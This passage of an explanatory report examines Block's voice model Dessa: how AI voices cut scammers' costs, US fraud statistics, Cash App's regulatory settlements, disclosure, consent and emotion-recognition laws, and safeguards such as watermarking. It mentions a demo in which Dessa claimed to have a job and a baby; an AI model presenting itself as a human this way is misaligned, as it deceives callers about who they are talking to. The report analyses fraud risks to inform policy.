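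Responding well is harder still, because a frightened caller may need help for ten minutes. In *MTR-DuplexBench*, Zhang and Cui (2025) tested full-duplex models on timing, safety and following instructions over several rounds of conversation. The models struggled to perform consistently from one round to the next.

A voice model that can detect fear could also harm customers. A company that can tell when someone is anxious about money could offer them advice or sell them a loan, and much of Block's growth comes from loans. There is no sign that Block plans to use Dessa this way, but a company whose model detects emotion needs rules about how it may use that information.

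### What changes when a scammer's software can hold a conversation?

Croucher, a senior editor at Newsweek, argues that a robotic voice used to be a safety feature because people knew immediately that they weren't talking to a human. Croucher accepts that natural voices could comfort lonely people and make health lines easier for elderly callers. But a criminal can use the same warmth to reassure a victim.

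The article's best argument is that scammers don't need to filter out skeptical people when software can talk endlessly. It cites a 2012 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, who asked why email scammers told such absurd stories about Nigerian princes. Herley concluded that handling replies takes scammers time, so an absurd story saves effort by putting off everyone except the most gullible.

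An AI voice could make scam calls profitable even when they rarely succeed. Suppose a successful call brings in $500. A half-hour call by someone paid $10 an hour costs $5, so at least one call in 100 has to succeed for the scammer to break even on average. At 1 cent a minute, an AI call of the same length costs 30 cents, so only about one in 1,700 has to succeed. The scammer can then afford to call people who are much harder to fool.

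Croucher gives two examples of imitated voices. In 2025 an impostor posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. In 2024 a consultant said the fake Joe Biden message sent to New Hampshire voters cost $150 to make. Neither case required a live conversation, because the impostor left voicemails and the Biden message was a recording.

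Block has not shown that Dessa can copy a particular person's voice, although its lab copied Joe Rogan's in 2019. But many scams need only a believable stranger. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, some of the costliest scams start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and persuade people to move their money to "protect" it. The victim has probably never heard the bank's real fraud team, so the scammer doesn't need to imitate a particular voice.

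Dessa would be bad at scamming people today. A scammer has to lead the victim through several steps, and Dessa can't read a script and lost track of a guessing game. PersonaPlex, NVIDIA's downloadable model, can follow a written role, so Block's decision to withhold Dessa does little to reduce the present danger. The risk would grow if Block or someone else combined Dessa's manner of speaking with a text model that could follow a plan.

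Official figures do not list AI voice fraud separately. The table shows the closest categories from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) alongside the FTC's total for impostor scams.

| Category | Reported US losses, 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related complaints (FBI) | $893 million | all uses of AI, including text and video |
| "Distress" scams (FBI) | over $5 million | fake emergencies, in which criminals may clone a relative's voice |
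| Technical and customer support scams (FBI) | $2.1 billion | with or without AI |
| Impostor scams (FTC) | $3.5 billion | with or without AI |

AI-related losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported to the FBI. Older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related total, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The FBI had not counted AI-related losses separately before, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, so its figures show no trend yet. They probably miss many cases, because a victim who took the voice for a real person would not mention AI. Some people may also blame AI when the impostor was human.

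On these figures, scams that clone a relative's voice are still a small part of fraud, and the larger danger is that AI could make common scams cheaper to run. Call-centre fraud, in which criminals pose as support staff or officials, cost victims over $2.9 billion in 2025. The FBI helped police in India make about 175 arrests connected to these call centres that year. If AI let scammers use fewer human callers, they would be harder to find.

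Before Dessa appeared, AI voices had already largely lost the robotic sound that warned listeners they weren't human. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of real ones. They judged only 41% of AI voices that did not copy a particular person to be human. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners recognised clones as AI only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

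Participants in both studies heard recordings and knew that some voices might be fake. People on a real call get no such warning, but they can ask questions and notice slow or odd replies. A model like Dessa could remove some of those clues by answering quickly and reacting naturally. As Croucher points out, this weakens the FBI's advice to listen to a caller's tone and word choice. The bureau also suggests agreeing on a secret word that only the family knows, which works however good the voice is.

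### Why the danger is greater for Cash App

Under US law, if someone breaks into a customer's account and makes a payment, the transfer is unauthorised and the provider generally has to investigate and refund it. If a caller persuades the customer to send the money, the customer has usually authorised the payment and has no similar right to a refund. A persuasive voice is most useful for scams in which customers send the money themselves, so they would bear much of the loss.

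Block has also handled the better-protected cases badly, according to regulators. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, ordered it to pay customers up to $120 million and to pay a $55 million penalty. The CFPB found that Cash App had weak security and that Block's investigations of disputed payments were "woefully incomplete". Claim Depot's *Cash App parent Block paying out $175 million in CFPB settlement* reports that Block agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, and that customers started receiving cheques on 8 June 2026.

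The CFPB found that for years the number on the back of the Cash App card led only to a recorded message. Customers who searched online for another number reached scammers posing as Cash App staff, who tricked them into giving up their passwords. The CFPB also found that Block knew about this and did not act in time.

The states followed in July 2026 with the $45 million settlement over Cash App's safety claims. It also requires Block to pay customers what the CFPB ordered, even if the federal government drops that order, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Consumers Were Left High and Dry* (2026). The Next Web's *Jack Dorsey's Block settles Cash App fraud claims with 46 states* (2026) calls the deal a sign that states are taking over work the CFPB has given up under the Trump administration.

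Block can't use Dessa to replace its phone staff while two legal orders apply, even if Dessa could answer every call at any hour, though it could use Dessa alongside them. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Stipulated General Judgment and Money Award* (2026), in which Block denies wrongdoing, requires "live human telephone communication" for at least 13.5 hours a day and human chat for at least 18. It also requires "live customer support" around the clock, without the word "human", which may leave room for an AI to answer the phone at night. The CFPB's order is stricter and requires a live person 24 hours a day.

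The Oregon judgment also makes it risky for an assistant to express sympathy about a payment problem without acting on it. A customer can report a wrong or unauthorised payment by speaking, and Block must then investigate promptly. If it can't finish within ten business days, it must provisionally credit the disputed amount. Suppose a caller tells Dessa, "I never sent that $300." If Dessa responds with a sympathetic gasp and changes the subject, Block may have received a legal notice without recording it. A textless model produces no transcript, so Block would need separate software to catch such reports, and would have to keep evidence for two years of how it handled them.

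### The rules a Dessa product would have to follow

Consent is the main issue when a company uses an AI voice to call people in the United States. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. A company generally needs consent before making such a call to a mobile phone, and written consent if it is selling something. People can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the law knowingly. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the commission's reading of this law, but it would be hard to argue that a generated voice isn't artificial.

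Square's phone-ordering service largely avoids this law because customers make the calls, but some states' disclosure rules would still apply. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to disclose that a chatbot, including one that speaks, is AI if a reasonable consumer could mistake it for a person. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI when a customer clearly asks. Dessa claimed in a demo to have a job and a baby, so it would need further training or a fixed announcement to comply.

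The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious, and to mark generated audio so that software can detect it. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for marking, but only for systems already on sale by the start date, so a new Dessa product would not qualify. The rules would affect Square more than Cash App, because Square has merchants in Ireland, France and Spain.

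Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most AI that infers workers' or students' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. A French café, for example, could not use Dessa to monitor its cashiers' moods. Companies may use emotion recognition on customers if they tell the customers, but the act classes it as high-risk and adds further duties. The Commission has proposed delaying those duties until as late as December 2027.

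Whether Dessa would count as emotion recognition is debatable. The act covers systems intended to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its introduction excludes physical states such as pain, so Block's example of a caller in serious pain might fall outside the rule, while detecting sadness or frustration could fall within it. Block could say that Dessa is intended for conversation, but it also advertises that Dessa "natively hears" emotion.

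Illinois has the most feared American law on voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. A company must give written notice and get a written release before collecting one, and people can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless. An ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, but in 2022 a federal judge let a customer pursue a claim against McDonald's over drive-through voice technology similar to what Square offers restaurants. The law exempts financial institutions covered by federal privacy law, which may protect Block but probably not a restaurant that uses its service.

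Running Dessa on the customer's device would reduce this risk. An Illinois appeals court ruled in 2022 that Apple did not possess the fingerprint and face data that iPhones store locally, and Block could make the same argument about voice data.

### Whose conversations did Dessa learn from?

Block doesn't say whose conversations it used to train Dessa or on what terms. Its privacy notice, which took effect two days before the announcement, covers only visitors to Dessa's website, so it doesn't establish whether Block trained Dessa on customers' calls.

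The source of the recordings matters because people consent to different things. Someone paid to record conversations for AI research has a fair idea of how a company will use them. A podcast guest expected strangers to listen, but probably didn't expect a company to build a voice from the recording. A customer who heard that a call "may be recorded for quality" has agreed to even less. Every conversation also has at least two speakers, so one person's permission is not enough.

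A company that has permission to use a voice for one purpose can also face a dispute if it uses the voice for another. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the AI company Lovo, saying they had sold recordings for limited purposes and then found clones of their voices on sale. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of their claims but allowed others under New York law to continue.

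Block says Dessa picks its own voice, so that voice might closely resemble one in the training recordings. The real person could then hear a voice like their own telling a stranger an invented life story. Dessa might also repeat private details from a recorded conversation. Neither has been shown to happen. Block could check by comparing Dessa's voices with those in the training set and searching the recordings for names that Dessa uses. It could also name its sources and let people withdraw their recordings before the next round of training.

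### Which safeguards has Block adopted?

The only safeguard clearly in place is restricted access, which keeps scammers from downloading Dessa. The table lists what Block has said about this and other common safeguards, and what would change if people ran Dessa on their own computers.

| Safeguard | Block's position | If people run Dessa themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | weights withheld, access for selected researchers | fails once somebody copies the weights |
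| Outside testers | safety researchers invited, no findings published | still useful, but Block can't withdraw a faulty copy |
| Telling people it is AI | stated on the demo page, no spoken disclosure announced | the user can hide it |
| Marking the audio | not mentioned | the user may be able to remove it |
| Logs and account bans | none announced | Block can't see or stop misuse |

A model can leak even when only approved people have access to it. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and somebody posted them online within about a week. Block can cut off testers if they use Dessa on its servers, but if it gives them copies for their MacBooks, it has to trust each of them to keep the files safe. Block has not said which it is doing.

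Block was right to invite outside testing of a new kind of model. Its value depends on whether the researchers can publish their findings and whether Block delays a release if the results are bad. Block has not promised either. The testers should also include people who investigate payment fraud, because an AI researcher may not know how a scammer keeps a frightened customer on the phone.

Audio marking usually adds a pattern that people can't hear but software can detect. It would help a social network label a fake clip or investigators trace one. It does much less for someone who answers a scam call, because ordinary phones don't check for marks and the phone network's compression may damage them. If marking is a separate step in the software, a person running Dessa locally could delete that step. Block could make removal harder by training the model to produce the mark.

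Spoken disclosure works well for honest businesses, but scammers will leave it out. Square, for example, could open each call with "I'm an AI assistant" and have separate software answer whenever someone asks whether they are talking to a person.

The best protection against fraud is a check that doesn't depend on the voice. Monzo, a British bank, shows customers in its app whether one of its staff is on the phone with them. Cash App could do the same, and could delay large first payments to strangers. Both measures would protect customers whichever voice model the scammer used, and Block could introduce them before it finds any use for Dessa.
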